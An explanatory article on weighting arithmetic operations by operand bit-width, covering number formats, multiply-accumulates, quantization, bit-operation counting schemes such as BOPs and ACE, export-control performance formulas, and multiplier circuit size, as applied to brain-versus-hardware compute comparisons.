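# Bit-Operations and Normalizing Compute by Operand Bit-Width in Brain and Hardware Comparisons

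## Why does the size of the numbers matter when comparing a brain with a chip?

Comparisons between the human brain and computer hardware usually use a single rate, the number of arithmetic operations per second. The usual method is to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to do what the brain does, then compare that with how many a given chip can perform. In the best-known recent attempt, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy titled *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second is enough.

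A count of operations per second leaves out the size of the numbers involved. Suppose two machines each perform 10¹⁵ multiplications per second, the first on 32-bit numbers and the second on 4-bit numbers. A bit is one binary digit, so a 32-bit number can take about four billion different values and a 4-bit number can take sixteen. The two machines have the same rate, but the first needs far more hardware because the number of logic gates in a multiplier grows roughly with the square of the width of its inputs. Comparing a chip with a brain is harder still, because nobody knows in advance whether the brain's elementary operations are closer to the 32-bit kind or the 4-bit kind.

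One response is to weight each operation by how many bits its numbers have. Researchers who shrink neural networks already do this, using a unit called the bit-operation. Applying this to brains requires some terms from computer arithmetic and a few from neuroscience.

### Integers and floating-point numbers

An operand is a number that an arithmetic operation takes as input, and its bit-width is the number of binary digits (bits) used to store it. A string of n bits can form 2ⁿ patterns. Equivalently, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of levels (Emer, Sze and colleagues, 2019, *DNN Model and Hardware Co-Design*).

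The simplest way to read a bit pattern is as a whole number. In four bits, 1101 means 8 + 4 + 0 + 1 = 13. To represent negative numbers, hardware commonly uses two's complement, in which the top bit counts as negative, so 1101 means −8 + 4 + 0 + 1 = −3. This four-bit format, INT4, covers −8 to 7, and the eight-bit version, INT8, covers −128 to 127. Neighbouring values in an integer format are always the same distance apart, which is awkward when some numbers in a calculation are a million times larger than others.

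Floating-point formats deal with that by working like scientific notation. Each number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a significand that holds its digits. Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, an industry standard for narrow formats, give the value of an ordinary number as

value = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

where S is the sign bit, E the stored exponent, M the stored fraction and m the number of bits in that fraction. The bias is a constant that makes negative exponents possible. Take the pattern 0 1000 101 in an 8-bit format with four exponent bits, three fraction bits and a bias of 7. The sign is positive, the exponent field holds 8 and the fraction field holds 5, so the value is 2¹ × (1 + 5/8) = 3.25. Written in binary, the significand here is 1.101. It has four digits, although the format stores only three,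 because the leading digit of an ordinary number is always 1 and the hardware can supply it. (Numbers very close to zero are an exception: an exponent field of all zeros signals a leading 0.)

That implicit 1 causes some confusion over names. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022) uses "mantissa" for the stored digits alone, so its E4M3 format has a 3-bit mantissa and a 4-bit significand. The draft standard in IEEE's *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* (2026) defines precision as the number of stored digits plus one, and the table below uses that definition.

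| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Significand width, with the implicit 1 | Largest magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 24 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 11 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 8 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 4 | 4 | 448 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 57,344 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| INT8 | 8 | none | 8 (sign included, no implicit 1) | 128 |
| INT4 | 4 | none | 4 (sign included, no implicit 1) | 8 |
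| 1-bit | 1 | none | 1 (the sign alone) | 1 |

Exponent bits determine a format's range, and significand bits determine its precision. FP16 and BF16 both have 16 bits but divide them differently between exponent and significand. FP16 can represent 1,001 exactly, but its largest value is below 100,000. BF16 can represent numbers near 100,000 (the closest is 99,840), but its values near 1,000 are four apart, so 1,001 rounds to 1,000. FP4 can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. The 1-bit format used in some experimental networks has only the values −1 and +1.

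The significand has its own column because it is the only part of a floating-point number that needs a multiplier. To multiply 3.25 by 1.5, the hardware adds the exponents, combines the signs, and multiplies the significands, which are 1.101 and 1.100 in binary. In the 8-bit format E4M3, each significand is four bits wide. The exact product, 4.875, needs a longer significand than either input, so it is rounded to 5 in E4M3.

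### Multiply-accumulates, FLOPs and accumulators

In most of the arithmetic in an artificial neural network, a layer takes a list of numbers (the activations) from the layer before it, multiplies each by a number fixed in training (a weight), and sums the products. Multiplying one activation by its weight and adding the product to the running sum is called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC. *A Scalable, Causal, and Energy Efficient Framework for Neural Decoding* (2025) writes it as a ← a + x·y, where a is the running sum. If a is 20, the activation is 5 and the weight is 3, a becomes 35. Multiplying an n-by-m matrix by an m-by-k matrix takes n·m·k MACs, so a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs takes a million MACs for each list of activations.

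By convention, one MAC counts as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The hardware analysis in *WrapNet* (2020) uses this convention, where a circuit that completes one MAC per clock cycle has a throughput of two operations per cycle. At one billion cycles per second, the circuit performs 2 × 10⁹ operations per second, and half a million such circuits together perform 10¹⁵.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, which Carlsmith defines as an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on a pair of floating-point numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these per second. The definition doesn't depend on how many bits the numbers have, so a 32-bit (FP32) multiplication and a 4-bit (FP4) multiplication each count as one FLOP. Integer operations are not strictly FLOPs, and chip makers quote them as operations per second. NVIDIA advertised 21 trillion operations per second in 16-bit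 floating point and 47 trillion in 8-bit integers for its 2016 Pascal generation, in a passage that Emer and colleagues reproduce.

Published speed comparisons can mix operations on numbers of different sizes. *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (Lemieux and Overton, 2026) compares the graphics card behind AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, with NVIDIA's Volta architecture of 2017. The card had a peak of 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP/s in FP32, and Volta reached 125 × 10¹² in FP16, which Lemieux and Overton describe as 80 times faster. Part of that gain came from doing more operations and part from doing smaller ones, and the ratio doesn't separate the two. They date NVIDIA's addition of 8-bit floating point to 2023 and 4-bit to 2025, so a chart of peak rates over time can easily change units along the way. Brain comparisons have the same problem. Carlsmith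 compared his estimates with a Volta chip, the V100, at about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which fits its 16-bit rate.

Even within one MAC, the widths differ. The accumulator, the register that holds the running sum, must be wider than the operands or it will overflow. In INT8, the largest product is −128 × −128 = 16,384, which takes 16 bits including the sign. The sum of 1,024 such products is 16,777,216, which takes 26 bits. Emer and colleagues give the general rule that N-bit operands make a 2N-bit product and the accumulator needs M more bits, with M between 10 and 16 for the popular networks of the time. Designers often use 32 bits regardless. *Energy awareness in low precision neural networks* (Spingarn Eliezer, Banner and colleagues, 2022) treats 4-bit operands with a 32-bit accumulator as an ordinary combination.

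Floating-point hardware follows the same practice. Micikevicius and colleagues expect operations on FP8 inputs to produce outputs in a higher precision, and Rouhani and colleagues specify an FP32 result when two long lists of narrow numbers are multiplied and summed. So an "FP8 operation" on a specification sheet generally means an 8-bit multiplication followed by a much wider addition. Anyone who weights operations by width has to decide how to count that addition.

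### Quantization

Quantization means storing a network's weights or activations in fewer bits by rounding them to a coarser set of levels. For example, INT4 quantization with a step of 0.1 turns the weights 0.7, −0.32 and 0.04 into the integers 7, −3 and 0, which stand for 0.7, −0.3 and 0. The step is a scale factor, an extra number that many weights share.

Because of these shared factors, "4-bit" storage takes slightly more than four bits per value. *MXCode* (2026) calculates the total by dividing the width of the scale factor by the number of elements that share it, then adding the width of each element. An 8-bit factor shared by 32 elements gives 4.25 bits per value, and one shared by 16 elements gives 4.5. The multiplier need not handle the extra fraction of a bit, because the arithmetic in the specification by Rouhani and colleagues multiplies only the elements and applies the scale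 factors outside the sum.

A toy example in Lemieux and Overton shows how little precision a network can sometimes need. Their network takes a number from 0 to 15, written as four bits, and decides whether it belongs to the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13). It has ten weights and three added constants. Trained in FP32, it has weights such as 2.661 and −1.358 and classifies all sixteen inputs correctly. A second set of values, all representable in FP4, has 1.0 and −0.5 in those places and also classifies every input correctly. Both versions perform ten MACs, or twenty operations, per answer, but the parameters take 416 bits in FP32 and 52 in FP4. A problem with sixteen possible inputs proves little about large models, but it shows that two networks with the same operation count can differ greatly in how many bits they use.

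A number can also have a different width in memory than in the multiplier. People who run language models on their own computers commonly store the weights in 4 bits because memory is their main constraint. According to *Integer-Exact Microscaling* (2026), deployed software then typically expands those weights to 16-bit floating point for the multiplication and processes prompts at the 16-bit rate. Calling such a system a 4-bit machine would therefore misdescribe its arithmetic.

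### What a synaptic event is

The comparison also needs a unit for the brain. The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialize in sending and receiving signals. Each neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. When that voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon to synapses, the junctions with other cells. At a typical synapse, the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarize the expected size of that change in one number, the synaptic weight, which changes with the recent activity of the two cells and with other factors.

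A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, which Carlsmith calls a "spike through synapse". A neuron with a thousand outgoing synapses produces a thousand synaptic events each time it fires. The total per second for a brain is the number of synapses times the average firing rate.

A synapse resembles a MAC in that it involves a weight, an incoming signal and a running total in the receiving cell. In the simplest model, though, a spike either arrives or doesn't, so each arrival just adds the weight to the total, with no multiplication. Engineers who build networks of artificial spiking neurons count this as a separate, less demanding operation, the accumulate, a ← a + x. A real synapse may do more than that, and it has no number format that specifies a bit width.

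Carlsmith quotes two early estimates of the brain's computing power that dealt with this in incompatible ways. In 1996, Robert Freitas multiplied neurons, synapses and firing rate to get about 10¹⁴ bits per second, then divided by the 64-bit word of a supercomputer to get roughly 10¹² FLOP/s. In 1998, Nick Bostrom did a similar multiplication with 5 bits per signal, but he counted each bit as one operation and reported 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith reasonably attributes most of the spread among such estimates to different synapse counts and firing rates, but the choice of unit also makes a 64-fold difference.

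### Three ways to weight an operation

For simplicity, we can assume that every operation on the two machines from the beginning multiplies two equally wide numbers. An unweighted count gives both machines 10¹⁵ operations per second. Linear weighting multiplies that count by the operand bit-width, giving 3.2 × 10¹⁶ for the 32-bit machine and 4 × 10¹⁵ for the 4-bit machine, a ratio of 8. Product weighting multiplies the count by the product of the two operands' bit-widths, which is 32 × 32 for the first machine and 4 × 4 for the second, so the ratio is 64.

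## How are bit-operations counted, and what other width weightings are in use?

In *UNIQ*, Baskin, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) compared image classifiers quantized to different widths. They counted bit-operations (BOPs) because a count of MACs doesn't depend on width, and later quantization papers adopted their unit.

In *HCM*, Karbachevsky, Baskin and colleagues (2020) count multiplying an n-bit number by an m-bit number as n·m bit-operations (BOPs). Adding two numbers counts as one BOP for each bit of the wider number. Multiplying an 8-bit activation by a 4-bit weight is therefore 32 BOPs, and adding the product to a 20-bit running sum is 20.

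### The formula for a layer

Baskin and colleagues worked out the count for a convolutional layer, the main building block of many image networks. Its input is a grid of positions with n numbers, called channels, at each position. A colour photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue. A filter is a small window, k positions wide and k high, with one weight for every number it covers, which makes nk² weights. To produce one output number, the layer places the filter over part of the grid, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and sums the nk² products. A layer with m filters produces m outputs at each position and so performs mnk² MACs there. With b_a-bit activations and b_w-bit weights, the count is

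BOPs ≈ mnk² × (b_a·b_w + b_a + b_w + log₂(nk²))

The factor in front is the number of MACs, and the bracket is the number of BOPs per MAC. Within the bracket, b_a·b_w is the number of BOPs for the multiplication, and the remaining terms are the number for the addition. These remaining terms sum to the width of the accumulator because an addition counts as one BOP per bit of its wider operand.

The accumulator has to hold the largest possible sum. Each product fits in b_a + b_w bits, and adding up nk² of them takes up to log₂(nk²) more. With 3×3 filters and 64 input channels, each output is a sum of 576 products. If the numbers are unsigned 4-bit, the largest product is 15 × 15 = 225, which takes 8 bits, and the largest sum is 576 × 225 = 129,600, which takes 17 bits. The formula gives 4 + 4 + 9.17 = 17.17 because it uses 256 instead of 225 as the largest product.

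If this layer also has 64 filters, it performs 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 MACs per output position. The table gives its compute at four bit-widths, with weights and activations at the same width.

| Operand width | Multiplication, BOPs per MAC | Addition, BOPs per MAC | Whole layer, BOPs per output position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 1,024 | 73.2 | 40.4 million |
| 8 bits | 64 | 25.2 | 3.29 million |
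| 4 bits | 16 | 17.2 | 1.22 million |
| 1 bit | 1 | 11.2 | 0.45 million |

Going from 8 bits to 4 cuts the bit-operations for multiplication by a factor of four but those for addition by only a third, so the layer's total falls by a factor of 2.7. Going from 32 bits to 1 cuts the total by a factor of 90, although multiplication alone falls 1,024-fold. Baskin and colleagues describe this as a point of diminishing returns that depends on the shape of the layer. Multiplication and addition contribute equally at about 4.2 bits here, or 4.6 with 512 input channels instead of 64, and below that width addition makes up most of the count.

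The printed formula covers one output position, but a layer repeats the work at every position in the image, and the published totals include this repetition. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has 11.7 million weights (374.4 million bits at 32 bits per weight). Using each weight once, at about 1,100 BOPs per weight, would take 13 billion BOPs, but Baskin and colleagues list 1,920 billion. The average weight is therefore used about 150 times per image.

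With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, their version of ResNet-18 takes 93.2 billion BOPs, a 20.6-fold saving compared with the 32-fold saving that the product of the widths alone would suggest. They list 220 billion for a rival method called Apprentice at the same nominal widths. The main difference is that Apprentice, like most methods of the time, left the first and last layers unquantized. Two networks that are both labelled "4-bit" can therefore differ more than twofold in BOPs.

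The bit-operation totals in *UNIQ* reflect real hardware less closely than they seem to, partly because of its quantizer. The quantizer spaces its levels unevenly so that each represents an equal share of the weights. A 4-bit weight is then a label for one of sixteen such levels, and an ordinary 4-bit multiplier can't use that label directly. Baskin and colleagues assume that a look-up table can be used instead, and they concede that their scheme is harder to build.

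They also count fetching a b-bit weight from external memory as b BOPs, so an 8-bit fetch counts one-eighth as much as an 8-bit multiplication. But *PikeLPN* (Neseem, McCullough and colleagues, 2024) puts the energy of fetching an 8-bit number from main memory at 810 times that of an 8-bit multiplication. By that standard, the BOP count for a memory fetch is several thousand times too low, so a BOP total is best read as a measure of arithmetic only.

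### Variants of the count

Some recent papers keep the accumulator term. *Hardware-Oriented Inference Complexity of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) uses BOPs for networks with mixed widths and a plain count of multiplications for comparisons at a single precision. *Hardware-Aware Design of a GNN-Based Hit Filtering Algorithm for the Belle II* (2026) also adds a small term for biases, the constants that a layer adds to its sums, when counting BOPs for a network that filters detector signals at a particle-physics experiment. The paper describes the result as a rough estimate that can't guarantee a network will fit on a particular chip.

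Other researchers drop the additions and use

BOPs = MACs × b_w × b_a

van Baalen, Louizos and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Bits*, and Wang, Lu and Blankevoort (2020), in *Differentiable Joint Pruning and Quantization for Hardware Efficiency*, both use this shorter form. In their work the count can also shape the network. *Bayesian Bits* is a training method that starts each part of a network at 2 bits and doubles the width where the extra precision is worth a penalty, which can be proportional to the BOPs involved. Wang and colleagues add the BOP count directly to the quantity that training minimizes. The choice of formula therefore affects which network comes out. Under the short form, cutting a layer from 4 bits to 2 saves three-quarters of its cost. With the additions included, the example layer would save just under half, so there would be less reason to give up the precision.

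Wang and colleagues chose BOPs because devices differ so much that measurements on one are a poor guide to the others, but they acknowledge that the count assumes ideal hardware. Typical chips support only widths that are powers of two, so they would run a 5-bit multiplication, which counts as 25 BOPs, as an 8-bit one, which counts as 64. The main result was a 53-fold reduction in BOPs for ResNet-18, from narrower numbers and removed channels together. If narrower numbers alone had produced it, the operands would be about 4.4 bits wide, and the formula with additions would give a reduction of about 29-fold for a layer like the example.

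Removing weights, known as pruning, needs its own adjustment. Wang and colleagues remove whole channels, so their MAC count falls and everything else follows. *Ps and Qs* (2021) deals with individual weights set to zero. For a fully connected layer with n inputs and m outputs, of whose weights a fraction f_p is zero, it uses

BOPs = mn × ((1 − f_p)·b_a·b_w + b_a + b_w + log₂(n))

The discount applies only to the multiplication. With the same adjustment, pruning 90% of the weights in the example layer at 4 bits saves 43% of the BOPs, and pruning all of them would still leave 52% of the original count. *End-to-end codesign of Hessian-aware quantized neural networks for FPGAs and ASICs* (2023) repeats the formula and explains that its design software removes multiplications by zero from the circuit. But removing a multiplication also removes the need to add its product, so the formula understates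 what pruning saves.

A published BOP figure does not always come from the formula printed next to it. *QONNX* (Pappalardo, Umuroglu and colleagues, 2022) introduced a file format for quantized networks and a set of sample networks with their BOP counts, and it prints the formula with the accumulator terms. Its smallest 2-bit network, a classifier of handwritten digits, has 59,008 MACs and is listed at 236,032 BOPs, which is exactly 59,008 × 2 × 2. The printed formula would give about a million. The 1-bit version is listed at 59,008 BOPs, while the formula would give roughly 712,000, about twelve times as many.

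A larger sample network shows how much one wide layer can matter. At 2 bits it has a listed 57,906,176 MACs, which at 4 BOPs each would be 232 million BOPs, but the table has 331 million. An older version of the QONNX documentation accounts for the difference: the first layer has another 1,555,200 MACs, which the software treated as 32-bit by 2-bit operations at 64 BOPs each. Under 3% of the MACs therefore make up 30% of the BOPs. The current QONNX documentation gives 164 million for its 2-bit example of this network, because the software now treats the first layer's input as 8-bit and skips weights that are zero. The total has halved with no change to the basic formula. (The table's entry for MobileNet, at 133 BOPs per MAC for a nominally 4-bit network, fits neither formula. Multiplying 4-bit weights by 32-bit activations would give 128.)

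Some papers also misprint the formula. *DNN Memory Footprint Reduction via Post-Training Intra-Layer Multi-Precision Quantization* (2024) has b_w × log₂(nk²) where Baskin and colleagues have b_w + log₂(nk²). Taken literally, that would raise the example layer's count by 63% at 8 bits and 71% at 4. Before comparing BOP totals from two papers, it helps to divide each total by its number of MACs and check the result.

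### Adding the widths instead of multiplying them

A year before *UNIQ*, Mishra, Nurvitadhi and colleagues at Intel used a different weighting in *WRPN* (2017). They defined a network's compute as its number of MACs times the sum of the two operand widths. They had added filters to each layer to make up for the accuracy lost to narrow numbers, so they needed a way to weigh the extra operations against the smaller size of each one.

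This scheme adds the operand widths, so a 32-bit MAC counts as 32 + 32 = 64 and a 1-bit MAC counts as 2. Going from FP32 to binary therefore reduces the count 32-fold, compared with 1,024-fold when the widths are multiplied. When both operands have the same width, the sum is twice the linear weighting.

The choice of width weighting can determine whether a design counts as saving compute. Doubling the filters in AlexNet multiplied its operation count by 3.9. Mishra and colleagues calculated that at 4 bits the enlarged network needed 49% as much compute as the 32-bit original, while weighting by the product of the widths would give 6%. With 1-bit weights and 32-bit activations, their table lists the enlarged network at 2.0 times the original's compute, while the product would give about one-eighth.

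Karbachevsky and colleagues call the sum a poor estimate of hardware because the area of the circuits they synthesized scaled with the square of the width. Mishra and colleagues' own specialized circuits gained up to 100-fold from narrower numbers, more than the sum allows. However, the sum is the number of bits that must reach the multiplier for each operation, so it fits a machine limited mainly by data movement.

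Research on binary neural networks, whose weights and activations are mostly single bits, has another linear rule:

cost = FLOPs + BOPs/64

In this formula, "BOPs" means binary operations (operations on single bits), not the product of operand widths. Zhang, Zhang and Lew (2021), in *PokeBNN*, trace the 64 to ordinary processors, where one 64-bit register can handle 64 binary operations in the time of one 64-bit floating-point operation. They call the measure CPU64 and extend it to 8-bit and 4-bit integers with factors of 1/8 and 1/16. *Bringing BNNs to Fast Event Processing* (2026) still uses the original rule, so both meanings of "BOPs" are in use.

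### ACE and the counting of bit-adders

Zhang and colleagues wanted a measure for chips designed for neural networks, where arithmetic takes a larger share of the energy than it does in an ordinary processor. They defined arithmetic computation effort, or ACE, as

ACE = Σ n_ij × i × j

where n_ij is the number of MACs that multiply an i-bit number by a j-bit number. This is the same arithmetic as the short form of the BOP count, but it comes with an argument for why the addition needs no term of its own.

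The argument is based on the bit-adder, a small circuit that takes three bits of equal place value and outputs a sum bit and a carry bit. (Three ones make 3, or 11 in binary.) Each bit-adder therefore reduces the number of bits by one. Multiplying an i-bit number by a j-bit number starts by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, which produces i·j bits. These bits join the ones already in the accumulator, and bit-adders reduce the total until only the accumulator's bits remain. This removes i·j bits, so multiplying the numbers and adding the product to the running sum takes i·j bit-adders.

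At low widths, this conclusion is far from the count in *UNIQ*. For a 1-bit MAC in the example layer, ACE gives 1 and the formula with an accumulator gives 12.2. Both can be right, for different circuits. Each filter produces 576 one-bit products, and their sum, at most 576, fits in 10 bits. A circuit that adds all the products at once must reduce 576 bits to 10, which takes about 566 bit-adders, or roughly one per product. A circuit that adds the products one at a time to an 11-bit register needs an 11-bit adder for every step. Zhang and colleagues also count only the adders that switch, reasoning that idle circuitry wastes little energy, although an idle adder still takes up space on the chip.

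They also point out that binary hardware can multiply wider numbers. To multiply two matrices of 4-bit numbers, it can split each into four matrices of single bits, multiply each of the first four by each of the second four, and add the sixteen results with the appropriate shifts. This gives product weighting a concrete meaning, since sixteen 1-bit multiplications can replace one 4-bit multiplication. Using a wide multiplier for narrow numbers is less efficient. The method that van Baalen and colleagues cite fits four 4-bit multiplications into a 16-bit unit, which matches the ratio of the widths, whereas product weighting counts the 16-bit multiplier as 256 and a 4-bit one as 16, a ratio of sixteen.

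To support ACE, Zhang and colleagues compared it with published energies for an addition plus a multiplication. The correlation was 0.992 for a 7-nanometre manufacturing process and 0.946 for an older 45-nanometre one, compared with 0.703 and 0.724 for CPU64. These correlations use only five formats at 7 nanometres and four at 45, none narrower than 8 bits. The data support the product rule between 8 and 32 bits, but applying it at 1 to 4 bits is an extrapolation.

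The same product is also used for compute-in-memory chips, which do their multiplications inside the memory array to avoid moving data. Designers usually report these chips' efficiency in trillions of operations per second per watt (TOPS/W). Because designs differ in operand width, many papers also give a "1-bit normalized" figure, usually by multiplying the measured efficiency by the input width and the weight width. A chip that achieves 100 TOPS/W with 4-bit inputs and 4-bit weights has a normalized figure of 1,600 TOPS/W. This figure does not measure how the chip would perform on actual 1-bit data, and it can look impressive next to an unnormalized figure from another paper.

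### What ACEv2 adds

ACE was defined for MACs, although the supplement to *PokeBNN* (2022) also assigns a value of 16 to each separate 16-bit addition. Neseem and colleagues argue that this definition leaves out too much, because networks also scale, shift and normalize individual values between layers, often in FP32. These elementwise operations account for less than 5% of the arithmetic energy in a full-precision network. For MobileNetV2, another image classifier, Neseem and colleagues estimate that the share rises to as much as 89% when the MACs are binary.

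Their extended measure, ACEv2, gives each kind of operation its own formula:

| Operation on an i-bit and a j-bit number | ACEv2 cost | At 32 bits | At 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | i·j − max(i, j) | 992 | 56 |
| Integer addition | max(i, j) | 32 | 8 |
| Floating-point addition | 6 × max(i, j) | 192 | not listed |
| Shift | i × log₂(j) / 5 | 32 | 4.8 |

The multiplication formula comes from counting the adders in a standard circuit. According to the supplement to *PikeLPN* (2024), a Dadda multiplier needs i² − 3i + 2 adders for two i-bit numbers, and a final adder needs 2i − 2 more, for a total of i² − i. Adding an i-bit integer addition brings the total to i², the ACE value for a MAC. Floating-point addition takes six times as much computation as integer addition because the hardware must align the two numbers' exponents and then normalize the result.

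The correlation between ACEv2 and measured energy at 45 nanometres was 0.991. Neseem and colleagues present this as an improvement on the 0.946 for ACE, but the ACEv2 figure is based on eleven separate multiplications, additions and shifts, while the ACE figure is based on four combined MACs. Two 32-bit multiplications in the ACEv2 data have far larger values than the rest and strongly influence the slope. The data again include no measurements below 8 bits.

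Adding a common type of elementwise activation function in FP32 raised the width-weighted compute of a 4-bit MobileNetV2 by about 30%, even though it involved only 6.1 million extra multiplications. If a brain comparison assigned only a few bits to each synaptic event, any other process in the cell that needed higher precision could similarly make up a larger share of the total than an unweighted count suggests.

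The work needed for a multiplication depends on the numbers' values as well as their widths. Multiplying by 8 (1000 in binary) only moves the digits three places, while multiplying by 13 (1101) means adding three shifted copies. *Computational Complexity Evaluation of Neural Network Applications in Signal Processing* (2022) measures this work by counting additions and bit shifts. A weight of b bits needs at most b − 1 additions, and a weight that is a power of two needs none. Restricting weights to powers of two cut the count about eightfold compared with evenly spaced levels. That analysis treats shifts as free, which makes sense when the weight is fixed and the shift can be built into the wiring. The ACEv2 figure for a shift is for a circuit that can shift by any amount.

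### Width in export controls and older performance formulas

US export controls on AI chips also depend on operand width. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) contains the October 2023 rule that rewrote the classification for advanced chips. It uses a quantity called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of MACs per second, and the factor of 2 converts MACs to operations. The bit length is the width of the wider input to the multiplication, so the accumulator's width is not counted. PolicyRisk's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak*, a summary of later changes to the licensing rules, lists TPP thresholds of 4,800, 2,400 and 1,600, alongside limits on performance density.

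This weighting is linear. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a 32-bit machine has a TPP of 32,000 and a 4-bit machine has a TPP of 4,000, so only the 32-bit machine is above the highest threshold. A chip that doubles its speed when operand width is halved has the same TPP at both widths, so a regulator can use one threshold for chips designed for different formats.

An earlier American formula, composite theoretical performance, also weighted operations by width. The government once used it to decide which computers needed an export licence. It multiplied the rate of operations on w-bit numbers by 1/3 + w/96, which is 1 at 64 bits and 2/3 at 32. A machine that could do two 32-bit operations in place of one 64-bit operation therefore gained a third in its rating. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced the formula with one based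 on 64-bit floating-point operations, partly because short operands had inflated ratings. Word length is also an input to two historical measures of computing power, Kenneth Knight's formula of the 1960s and a later one by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The economist William Nordhaus used Moravec's formula in his history of the cost of computing.

The weightings diverge most when the two operands have different widths. The table below compares them for one MAC in the example layer. Units differ between rows, so only the ratios within a row are meaningful.

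| Weighting | 32 × 32 bits | 4 × 4 bits | 1 × 1 bit | 32-bit activation × 1-bit weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted (two operations per MAC) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| TPP (two operations × wider input) | 64 | 8 | 2 | 64 |
| Sum of widths | 64 | 8 | 2 | 33 |
| BOPs including the addition | 1,097 | 33 | 12 | 74 |
| Product of widths, or ACE | 1,024 | 16 | 1 | 32 |

Replacing a 32-bit weight with a 1-bit weight reduces the weighted operation count by 97% if the operand widths are multiplied, by 48% if they are added, and not at all under the TPP rule. The choice of rule matters for synapses, where a one-bit spike may be paired with a weight of several bits.

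### Legal thresholds that ignore width

Laws on the training of AI models generally count operations without weighting them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. California's 2025 law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations.

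A US rule of January 2025 used both approaches. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, extended its controls on chips, which depend on TPP, and created a control on the weights of certain closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations of any width. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. The two approaches can be consistent with each other. A chip control limits a physical resource, and wide multipliers use more of it. A training threshold is a proxy for what the finished model can do, so an unweighted count is reasonable there if narrow operations contribute about as much to a model's abilities as wide ones.

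## Why does a multiplier grow roughly with the square of operand width?

A multiplier circuit does long multiplication, which pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other. Two n-digit numbers therefore have n² digit products. In binary, 13 is 1101 and 11 is 1011, and the working looks like this:

```
          1 1 0 1     13
        × 1 0 1 1     11
        ---------
          1 1 0 1     13 × 1
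        1 1 0 1       13 × 2
      0 0 0 0         13 × 0
    1 1 0 1           13 × 8
  ---------------
  1 0 0 0 1 1 1 1     143
```

Each bit of 11 contributes one row, either a shifted copy of 13 or zeros. Every digit in the four rows is the product of one bit from each number, which is 1 only when both bits are 1. A single AND gate can compute each product, so sixteen AND gates produce all four rows at once. An 8-bit multiplier needs 64 AND gates and a 32-bit one needs 1,024. Operands of different widths, n and m, need n·m. If one operand is a single bit, there is only one row and nothing to add up.

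Adding the rows takes more circuitry than producing them. Full adders, which the ACE count calls bit-adders, do the adding. The simplest design, the array multiplier, adds the rows one after another. According to *Arithmetic Circuits*, a chapter of the 1990 textbook *Introduction to Algorithms* by Cormen, Leiserson and Rivest, the array has n² − n full adders, plus about n more in a final adder that produces the upper half of the answer. The total is about n², or about 16 full adders at 4 bits and 1,024 at 32 bits. Each of the textbook's full adders contains seven gates, so the adders make up most of the multiplier.

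Adding two numbers needs only one full adder per digit position. To add 13 and 11, four full adders each handle one column and pass a carry to the next. A 32-bit adder built this way has 32. This design is slow because a carry may have to pass through every position. Faster adders work out the carries in parallel, and their size still grows roughly in proportion to width. Brent and Kung's *A Regular Layout for Parallel Adders* describes an n-bit adder with area proportional to n and delay proportional to log n. Going from 4 bits to 32 therefore makes an adder about 8 times larger and a multiplier about 64 times larger, which is why the BOP formula weights the two operations differently.

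### Booth encoding and adder trees

Designers have two standard ways to improve on the plain array. Booth encoding reduces the number of rows by rewriting one operand in base 4 with the digits −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. In this form, 11 is 16 − 4 − 1, so 13 × 11 becomes 208 − 52 − 13, which has three rows instead of four. The rows remain easy to produce because doubling a binary number only requires shifting it, and negating it only requires inverting its bits and adding 1. For unsigned 32-bit numbers, Booth encoding leaves 17 rows.

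Halving the rows doesn't halve the circuit, because each remaining position needs a larger selector to pick the right multiple, in place of an AND gate. In *To Booth or not to Booth*, Paul and Seidel (2002) count an AND gate as 2 units of circuit size, a selector as 10 and a full adder as 14. Each digit position then takes 24 units instead of 16, but there are half as many positions, so the saving approaches 25% for very wide numbers. For 53-bit operands, the significand width of 64-bit floating point, it is just under a fifth. Booth encoding lowers the gate count only at 13 bits, 15 bits and from 17 bits upwards, and at 8 bits their formulas give about 31% more gates with it. It can still be worth using for speed, and Paul and Seidel find larger gains once they include the wiring. These gains are all constant factors, so the circuit's size still grows with the square of the width.

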